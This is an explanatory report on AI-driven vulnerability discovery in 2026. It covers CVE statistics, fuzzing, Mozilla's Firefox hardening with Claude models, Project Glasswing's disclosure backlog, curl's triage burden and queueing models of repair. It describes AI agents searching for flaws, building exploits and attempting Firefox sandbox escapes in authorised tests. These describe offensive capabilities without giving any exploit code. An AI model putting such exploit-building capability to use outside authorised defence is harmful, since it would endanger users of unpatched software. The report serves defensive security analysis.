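Counts of CVE entries for 2026 differ mostly because they stop at different dates. CISA said in late September that more than 67,000 had appeared, and Rosendahl put the total above 70,000 at the end of that month. GTIG's ratio of one in 431 implies roughly 61,000 by the end of August, which is consistent with both. Greig cites a projection of 96,000 for the whole year, but if every month from October on had as many new entries as August, the total would pass 100,000.

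The two claims that disclosures "doubled" are also based on different periods. GTIG compares August 2026 with January 2026, and Talos compares 2026 with 2025.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a much lower total of 21,667 flaws for January to June, an increase of only 8%. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence firm, compiles its own catalogue, which included 6,808 flaws that were not yet in the NVD. Its catalogue is therefore not a subset of the CVE list, and dividing VulnCheck's or CISA's count of exploited flaws by Flashpoint's total would be meaningless.

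CVE totals also depend on who requests and assigns the numbers. VulnCheck links a jump in the number of exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to security firms that began assigning far more CVE numbers to WordPress add-ons. GTIG notes that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number, which lowers the totals. CVE records also have no standard label for AI discovery, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase is due to AI.

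### Why attacks come late or go unseen

A flaw that nobody has exploited yet may be difficult to use. Help Net Security contrasts two flaws from Mandiant's 2023 study. Attackers used a login error in a WordPress payment add-on soon after an exploit became available, because it was simple enough to automate. They took much longer to use a memory error in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they had to defeat several protections on each device. The ExploitGym results suggest that AI may shorten such delays, though turning protections back on defeated most of the exploits in those tests.

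Other obstacles depend on the victim. Rapid7 points out that attackers need a target with a suitable configuration where they can reach the faulty code, and they may also need a login. A flaw in an optional feature is useless against companies that have switched the feature off.

Attackers have little need for new flaws while old ones still work. Cisco Talos found that a 12-year-old flaw was still among the ten most exploited, although React2Shell, disclosed in December 2025, became the most targeted flaw within weeks.

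Publicity and sample exploits don't reliably predict attacks. Of the 2023 flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks. Public exploits have probably become a weaker signal since then. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

Low exploitation rates for new flaws are provisional because attacks can begin long after disclosure. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, 30% of exploited flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. Flaws disclosed in August 2026 could still be added to lists of exploited flaws in 2028, so GTIG's 0.23% rate will almost certainly rise. VulnCheck says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with discovery.

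Some attacks never enter the figures, because the victim has to notice the break-in, someone has to work out which flaw the intruder used, and one of them has to publish the finding. The intruder in the Ivanti case deleted the device's logs, and a less closely watched victim might never have learned which flaws he had used. Even when investigators identify a flaw, they often don't publish when it was first used. GTIG warns in its review of zero-day exploitation in 2025 that its counts may change as past incidents come to light.

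Better monitoring can also make attackers look faster or busier than before. CPO Magazine suggests that the apparent surge in zero-days in 2023 may partly reflect better detection. This makes long-term trends less certain, but it isn't a reason to think recent counts are too high.

To check the lists against direct observation, VulnCheck puts real, vulnerable machines on the internet as decoys and records who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list, so a company that patched urgently only when CISA listed a flaw would have had no warning about the other 49.

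## Can defenders use AI to find the flaws first, and will the flaws run out?

A software maker that finds a flaw first can write the patch without racing an attacker. The maker of the freight company's server had nearly 23 months to find the missing check before an outside researcher did. Reading a large program closely enough to notice such mistakes used to cost more than most makers would pay, but AI has made it much cheaper. How much this protects users depends partly on how many flaws remain for attackers to find.

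### How an AI system looks for flaws

A typical system goes through six steps. The example is the freight company's server software.

1. **Map the code.** An agent reads the source code and notes where data from outside comes in, such as the login page, and which parts of the program trust that data.
2. **Choose targets.** Much of a program never handles anything an attacker controls. The system ranks the files and puts the login code near the top.
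3. **Search.** Many agents work in parallel, each on its own file, with instructions to find a flaw there.
4. **Reproduce.** An agent that suspects a missing check writes a test and runs it. Here it would send a login request without a password and see whether the server lets it in. If the test fails, the agent revises its theory or drops it.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Two agents may reach the same mistake by different routes, or the maker may already know of it.
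6. **Report.** The maker's programmers receive a description, the test and an estimate of severity, and begin triage.

The most detailed public account is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), about securing its Firefox browser. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code, and they produced too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. A programmer can spend hours disproving a false report that a model generated in seconds. Agents that run their own tests changed this, because they can discard most of their wrong guesses before a person sees them.

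A successful test can still mislead if it relies on something a real attacker could not do. Firefox runs the contents of web pages in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. When Mozilla's agents look for a way out, they are allowed to rewrite only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, which an attacker who had taken over the process could also rewrite.

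Mozilla started with a few agents and watched them work, then ran many at once on temporary virtual machines. It found that the core instruction could stay simple, but that the rest of the process had to be tailored to Firefox: choosing targets, recognising known bugs, and getting each fix reviewed and released. Once that was in place, switching to a newer model was easy.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, an earlier way to automate the search for flaws, involves feeding a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and recording which ones crash it. Barton Miller and students at the University of Wisconsin began doing this in 1988 and crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tried. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and make further random changes to the inputs that reach new parts.

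A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs a second without any understanding of the program, but it detects only crashes and similar errors. If the freight company's server let someone in without a password, a fuzzer would normally record no error. Fuzzers also tend to miss flaws that need an unlikely combination of conditions. One of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla describes, which fuzzers had missed for years, required a table with one unusual setting and more than 65,535 rows.

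AI and fuzzing find some of the same flaws, and they work well together. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, which describes an earlier collaboration, notes that some of the less serious AI findings were of a kind fuzzers usually catch, while others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla then built its AI system on top of its fuzzing equipment.

Fuzzing became routine. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source projects that started in 2016, had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, studied about 23,000 bugs that the service had reported. A newly enrolled project typically got two or three reports a day at first. The rate then fell to three or four a week and stayed there, because programmers kept adding new bugs. Recent code changes caused about 20% of the first bugs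 reported in a project, but 92% of those reported after the first few hundred.

Fuzzing found most of the old bugs it could detect, but it missed others, including a 20-year-old memory error that Mozilla's AI system found in Firefox. When a method stops finding bugs, it may only have reached its limit, and other bugs may remain.

### Firefox, Big Sleep and Cloudflare

In early 2026, Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to search Firefox for bugs and reported more than 100 to Mozilla, including 22 security flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla brought in several engineering teams and handled the reports much like an emergency. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

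| How Mozilla learned of the bugs it fixed in April 2026 | Security bugs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |
| All | 423 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, but Mozilla does not usually check whether anyone could build a working attack from it. It assumes that certain kinds of memory error might be exploitable and spends the time finding more of them. Not every bug is therefore enough to take over a computer, and an attacker would need to combine most of the serious ones with others.

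Mozilla's logs show that the agents also tried many times, without success, to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in the browser's more privileged process. Outside researchers had escaped this way several times, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case.

More than 100 people contributed code to the April fixes. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google's Chrome team was similarly busy that summer, with a record 429 fixes in June.

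Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had shown earlier that the approach could work. In 2024 its developers gave it recent changes to SQLite, a database program built into many other products, and asked it to look for related mistakes. It found an exploitable memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. The team then tried to find the same error by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time.

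In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day, and the team used those signs to decide where to search. Google believes it fixed the flaw before the attackers could use it.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems during Project Glasswing. A bug isn't always a vulnerability, so this total can't be compared directly with Mozilla's.

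### Is Anthropic's model better at this than others?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, says Mythos Preview is not superior. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complains that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims until the model's superiority became common wisdom. He also objects that Anthropic has not released the details outsiders would need to check its figures. One of his readers replied that without those data, Schneier could not know that the claim was false either.

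Several facts support him. Big Sleep was finding serious flaws long before Mythos Preview existed. Mozilla writes that it found an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could use. It also attributes April's results to both better models and much better techniques for directing them, so the jump from about 65 fixes to 423 can't be credited to the model alone.

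On the other hand, Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of April's fixes, and the other models in the same system for about 37. Mozilla reports that each new model improved the whole process, from spotting a bug to explaining it. But a team with a promising new model will probably give it most of the work, so the eight-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference between the models. Mythos Preview also led the ExploitGym tests in May, though those measured how well models build exploits, not how well they find flaws.

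A fair comparison would give each model the same files, tools and budget, and count the distinct flaws that programmers confirmed. Without such a comparison, the evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was somewhat better in the spring of 2026, by an unknown margin. Schneier's claim is better supported if he means that a defender could find plenty of serious flaws without it. The lead did not last long. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found 81 flaws in a browser that Mozilla had already been searching with Mythos Preview for months.

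### Estimating how many flaws are left

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They can do so only if finding flaws makes the remaining ones noticeably scarcer. Two weeks after Holley's statement, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the overlap between two searches gives an estimate. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose one searcher finds 200 flaws in a program and a second finds 150, of which 30 are also on the first list. The first searcher had found 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If that is also the share he found of all the flaws, then 200 is 20% of the total:

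total ≈ 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the two have found 320 different flaws (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 remain.

The calculation assumes that the program does not change between the searches and that someone can reliably tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that the searches are independent, so that a flaw found by the first searcher is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Independence fails if some flaws are easier to find than others, or if both searchers tend to find and miss the same kinds of flaws.

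Similar AI models violate the last assumption badly. Suppose the program really has 1,000 flaws, 200 of them easy for current models to find and 800 hard. The first model again finds 200 flaws, 160 easy and 40 hard, and the second again finds 150, 120 easy and 30 hard. Even if chance alone decides which flaws they find within each group, they will share about 96 easy flaws and one or two hard ones. The formula now gives a total of about 308. The models have found about 250 different flaws between them, so the maker would conclude that about 55 are left, when there are really about 750.

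The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team searches only the browser's graphics code and another only its networking code, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high.

People who use AI to search for flaws seem to find the same ones. In May 2026, according to Slashdot, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable, with "enormous duplication". He told people that if they had found a bug with an AI tool, somebody else had probably found it too. The duplicates may come only from the part of the code that current tools handle well, so they don't show that Linux has few flaws left.

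### What is a fix worth?

Duplicate discoveries make estimates less reliable, but they suggest that fixing the flaw is more valuable. If two honest researchers independently find a flaw with AI, an attacker with a similar model might well find it too, and fixing it prevents the attacker from using it. If nobody else would have found the flaw, fixing it prevents no attacks, and the published patch may show attackers how to break into systems whose owners are slow to install it.

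In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how quickly people found vulnerabilities in several operating systems as each version aged. If the supply were running out, the rate should have fallen. He could not rule out a constant rate, and he concluded that there was no good reason to think that disclosing vulnerabilities reduced the total cost of break-ins.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) obtained a clearer result by tracing the age of individual pieces of code. It covered seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Reports of flaws in the oldest code became rarer over time, but the decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws that came to light during the study. Old flaws had a chance to run out because 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed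 since the study's starting point. Flaws might not run out in code that programmers rewrite constantly.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same vulnerability. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20% of them within a year.

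The studies covered different flaws. The private group presumably kept exploits it expected to last, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching for flaws at once, often for rewards.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose attackers would do $10 million of damage if they found a certain flaw as a zero-day, and publishing the patch leads to $800,000 of damage at companies that install it late. If attackers have a 5.7% chance of finding the flaw within the year, the fix prevents $570,000 of expected damage, which is less than it causes. At 15 to 20%, it prevents $1.5 to $2 million. The result also depends on the period, since RAND's 5.7% annual rate gives a chance of about 16% over three years, which is enough to justify the fix.

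AI has probably made rediscovery more common than it was in 2017, so fixing a flaw does more good. But AI also lets attackers turn a patch into an exploit faster, which makes publishing a patch riskier. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits for gaining extra privileges. Still, leaving a flaw unfixed only makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find it, and that is now true of fewer flaws. Rescorla's argument against searching for flaws has therefore become weaker, and installing patches late has become more dangerous.

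Fixing flaws can also help before they run out. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that a steady increase in the number of new vulnerabilities discovered requires exponentially more machines. If something similar holds for AI, removing the easy flaws forces attackers to use more computing for each one they find, even if thousands remain.

### Is the supply running out yet?

The most hopeful sign so far came on 8 November 2026, when Torvalds announced a test version of Linux. His message, *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026), relays a colleague's claim that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports in bpf, the part of the system that runs small programs safely inside the Linux core. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes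 The Register's broader reading that the worst may be over.

His remark was about the backlog. If an area gets 40 reports a week and its maintainers fix 50, the backlog shrinks, but the reports may keep coming at 40 a week for years. Other signs were less encouraging. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that in August Torvalds had called large numbers of fixes the new normal. Test versions normally get smaller as a release approaches, but González (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* that the fifth one for Linux 7.4 was still full of fixes at the end of November. AI may not be the only cause. Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026) mentions that developers expect this version to receive long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work into it.

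Firefox's numbers have stayed high too. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. April's figure of 423 covers a whole month, whereas Firefox 159 came out only two weeks after Firefox 158, according to Mozilla's list of security advisories. Two releases of that size a month would fix about 330 flaws, still more than ten times the 2025 level.

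Comparing CVE counts would be misleading. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE entries, but it now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Comparing only the entries would show a large increase in flaws that never happened. The number of flaws fixed also varies between releases. In late September, updates to Chrome and Firefox together fixed just over 100 (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*).

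The newer flaws seem about as serious as the earlier ones. Mozilla rated 65% of those in Firefox 159 as high severity, compared with 66% of the 271 in April. If the worst flaws were running out first, that share should have fallen. But the supply of flaws could be shrinking even if the count holds steady, because the models have improved and Mozilla has had time to search more of the code. A better test would be to run April's model again, with the same budget, on files that nobody has changed except to fix flaws, and see whether it finds fewer.

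### New code, new flaws

Programmers add flaws while others remove them. Developers made a record 19,671 changes to Linux between version 7.3 and the first test version of 7.4, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Many of these changes were fixes, but any change can introduce a new mistake.

AI now writes a good deal of new code, and its security record has been poor. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in situations where security mistakes are common, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 the security firm Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results, with little improvement in newer models. Both studies chose risky tasks and tested short pieces of code without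 review, so these are not the rates in finished software. Today's coding agents can also test and correct their own work.

Even if AI-written code is no worse than human code, the amount of it is a problem because people still have to review it. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux developer, told The Register that AI-generated changes had gone from appearing weekly to making up half of what he saw in review. In November he announced that he would stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. When reviewers do less, flaws they would have caught are more likely to reach users.

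In a simple model, each year's search removes 30% of the flaws in a program, while new code adds 100. The number of flaws settles at about 333, where the 30% removed equals the 100 added, however many years the search continues. If AI doubles the amount of new code and the code is no safer, that level doubles to about 667. A search that removes 60% a year would bring it back to about 333.

A software maker can also release fewer new flaws by searching each change before releasing it. In May, Mozilla was planning to have its AI system do this for Firefox, and expected the searches to work at least as well as searching whole files. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users, so the fix does not expose anyone who is slow to install patches.

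## Why are most AI-found flaws still unfixed?

Mozilla had more than 100 people to work on its 423 security fixes in April, but many of the open-source projects that other software depends on have only a few maintainers, often volunteers. The best public record of what happens to AI-found flaws in such projects comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects, reports flaws to their maintainers, and publishes running totals for this work.

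### The first 75 patches

By 22 May, Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those serious ones. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

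Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were well under 90 days old. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. And many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

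Companies patched their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies could fix their own software, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer and a disclosure process.

### The dispute over the November figures

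The totals below cover flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
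| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reached a harsher result from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 7,349 findings made public and only 217 marked fixed, which looks to him like "a staggering failure". Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and the ledger had gained 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's full breakdown:

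| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| All | 7,349 |

Calling these entries "made public" is misleading, because most of them show little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic did not change those details, but they can't learn from it what the flaw is.

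Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but this is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because 87% of the findings had never reached them. Of the 5,087 that had, maintainers had patched 12%, up from 6% in May. Most of the gap between findings and fixes therefore arises before anyone outside Anthropic and its reviewers sees a report. Adding reviewers might not be enough to close it, because the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest may be duplicates or may have reached maintainers another way, but Anthropic also says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

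KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI news site, reports that Anthropic counts 629 patches, almost three times the ledger's 217. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain why so many patched flaws still have the status "reported". Anthropic's count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that count, maintainers released about 208 patches in the period for which the ledger shows 15. Fixing had not stalled, though it was still slow compared with the thousands of reports.

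Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates, 23% of the ledger, therefore show that Anthropic was poor at recognising when two of its findings were the same bug, and the 37,966 suspected flaws probably include many repeats too. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as proof of his earlier warning that the longer findings wait, the more likely it is that somebody else finds and fixes the flaw first. Better evidence for that warning is the 18 flaws he found in September that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

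Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the checked findings are real. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic tells the firms to put serious findings first, so the figure can't be applied to the rest. It also includes bugs that were already known and bugs that a maintainer will probably never fix. The severity ratings are even less reliable. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

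The ledger leaves out partners' fixes to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271 in Firefox 150. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and nobody has published how many they have fixed. The ledger is therefore a fair test of Anthropic's open-source reporting, but not of Project Glasswing as a whole.

Finally, VulnCheck argues that the flaws are not very dangerous, since attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic (0.45%). But exploitation is rare among all flaws, and even a serious flaw will never be exploited if everyone patches it in time. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. KIberblick's author also runs a small AI search for flaws, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings because a person checks each one first. His search covers only 15 projects,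 however, so he could choose ones that respond.

### What a report costs a volunteer project

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with about thirty billion installations according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Seven maintainers handle its security reports. At the start of 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was still complaining about worthless AI reports, as heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* recalls. Such reports described, at great length, flaws that did not exist. Mythos Preview did better that spring, but not as well as it first appeared. Of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real flaw of low severity.

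Since then the invented flaws have almost disappeared, and the maintainers now struggle with large numbers of mostly accurate reports. Handling a good report still takes a lot of work. Someone has to reproduce the problem, check that the behaviour isn't documented and intended, and decide whether it is a vulnerability or just a bug. If it is a vulnerability, the maintainers agree on its severity, write and test a fix, look for the same mistake elsewhere, identify the affected versions, and write a public advisory.

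The worst curl flaw in years went through all of this in 29 days. A researcher at Anthropic found it with a new tool called OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September 2026. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours but took care not to introduce new mistakes by rushing. They shortened their usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks and published the fix on 14 October, together with fixes for 21 lesser flaws.

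OSS Scanner opened to other projects on 8 October. Before then, an outside firm normally checked each finding before a maintainer saw it, unless the maintainer had asked for everything. Projects that join the scanner get regular free searches, and the results go straight to them without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had managed to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Participating projects learn of flaws sooner but have to do the triage themselves. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) observes that this solves a problem for Anthropic, but whether it also solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have.

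Because Anthropic skipped the review, some maintainers probably received reports of the same bug twice. By the launch, it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. On 2 November it counted only 3,225, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings.

curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November one automated email brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which the model itself rated as low severity. An early count, which VulnCheck used against Anthropic, had curl rejecting 19 of the first 34, confirming six and still considering nine. Stenberg later published the verdict on all 45:

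| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 11% correctly identified a vulnerability, while 91% correctly identified something in the code that needed fixing. Most of what curl rejected was therefore a real problem that didn't qualify as a vulnerability. The 11% figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. The batch is poor evidence against Anthropic's 94.2%, because that figure covers findings that a firm had reviewed, and nobody had reviewed these.

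The distinction makes less difference to the maintainers than it might seem, because they had to read all 45 reports, which Stenberg found far too long, and fix 41 problems that no user was known to have run into. Many reports included a proposed patch, but most of the patches needed more human work. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. curl had handled its serious flaw in September, but the new batch still strained its maintainers.

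By then the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly two a week. They had already refused all vulnerability reports for all of July to rest and do other work. Paying customers still had support during the pause, and Stenberg knew of no harm from it, though he could not rule it out.

### The backlog as a queue

Suppose a small team can fix 10 flaws a week and receives 8 reports. It has time to spare, but reports don't arrive evenly. Three may come on a quiet Monday and none until Friday, and some take much longer to fix than others. A standard formula gives the average number of open reports, including the one the team is working on:

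average open reports = reports received / (fixes possible − reports received)

In a simple queueing model, a team that can fix 10 reports a week and receives 8 has an average of 8 / (10 − 8) = 4 open at a time. If it receives 9.5, the average is 9.5 / 0.5 = 19. The workload grows by less than a fifth, but the average time from report to fix rises from half a week to two weeks. At 80 reports a week, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by 70 every week and there is no stable average. After ten weeks, 700 reports are open, and a new one will wait 70 weeks.

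The formula assumes that reports arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that the time needed to fix each one also varies randomly. It also assumes that the team handles one report at a time from a single queue and drops none. Real reports often come in batches, like curl's 45, which makes the backlog longer even when the average rate is the same. The growth of 70 reports a week doesn't depend on randomness in arrivals or fix times, because it is the 80 received minus the 10 fixed.

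A team can fix serious flaws first instead of working through a single queue. If only 8 of the 80 reports are serious, it has time to fix those and can leave the rest for later. But it has to find those 8 first. Suppose checking a report takes a tenth as long as fixing a flaw. Checking all 80 then takes as long as 8 fixes, which leaves time for only 2, and the backlog of serious flaws grows by 6 a week. If someone else reliably picks out the 8 serious reports, the same team can fix them all.

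Anthropic's totals resemble two such queues, one after the other. Each week, about 638 suspected flaws join the first queue, 149 leave it as reports to maintainers, and maintainers patch 23. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. At the average pace since May, the 32,879 suspected flaws still unreported in November would take more than four years to work through, even if the model found no more. Many will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but someone still has to check them.

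The second queue averages about seven reports for each of the 680 projects. That average understates the load on some projects, because the reports are unevenly spread and Anthropic is only one of many senders. All of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl received in recent months involved AI in some way.

### A model of discovery outpacing repair

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) applies the queue to a whole organisation. It models a network of connected systems, each with its own hidden flaws, backlog and repair capacity. In the model, AI multiplies the rate at which hidden flaws are found. As in the simple example, a backlog stays under control only if, over the long run, usable findings arrive more slowly than the organisation can repair them.

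The backlog can shrink over time, because in the long run AI can't find more flaws than programmers add. Faster discovery first exposes a flood of old flaws, and after that the workload depends on how quickly programmers add new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 old flaws and gains 5 new ones a week, while its team fixes 10 a week. If AI found all the old flaws at once, the team would need 200 weeks to catch up.

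The paper adds two ways in which a backlog does more harm than its size suggests. Triage gets worse under overload. If *L* is the number of findings divided by the number the organisation can properly assess, then above *L* = 1 the quality of triage is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + γ(*L* − 1))

where γ is how sensitive the team is to overload. The danger from each open flaw is divided by *Q*. With γ = 1 and three times as many findings as the team can assess, *Q* is one third and the danger triples, because serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Open flaws also help an intruder spread. The more of them a system has, the more easily a break-in next door reaches it.

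Faghani simulated 260 systems in a network where a few hubs connect most of the others, with flaws being discovered at eight times the normal speed. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657, weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.828, and doing both gave 0.623. These results support the paper's conclusion that combining the two remedies works best. The paper also concludes that dividing such a network can limit the spread better than faster repair alone, but in these results faster repair lowered risk more than weakening connections did and accounted for most of the combined reduction.

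None of the simulation's settings come from a real organisation, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement. The condition for a stable backlog holds without the simulation, but the ranking of remedies could change with different settings.

### Does the 90-day convention still fit?

In May, Anthropic expected many more patches as the 90 days ran out. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports it had sent by May were more than five months old. If 28% of them were duplicates or later withdrawn, as in the whole ledger, about 1,150 remain. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in this group, more than 500 flaws would still have had no known patch long after 90 days. Some maintainers may have fixed theirs quietly, but the 90-day convention has not worked as well here as it did for Project Zero, which reported far fewer flaws, mostly to large companies.

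A disclosure deadline can push a software maker to fix a flaw sooner if it has been putting other work first, but it doesn't help a volunteer team that lacks the time. If a project receives 80 reports a week and fixes 10, most will miss the deadline, however long it is. The finder must then either publish unfixed flaws or ignore its own deadline. In June, Garrity found that ten of Anthropic's reports were more than 90 days old and still had no details published.

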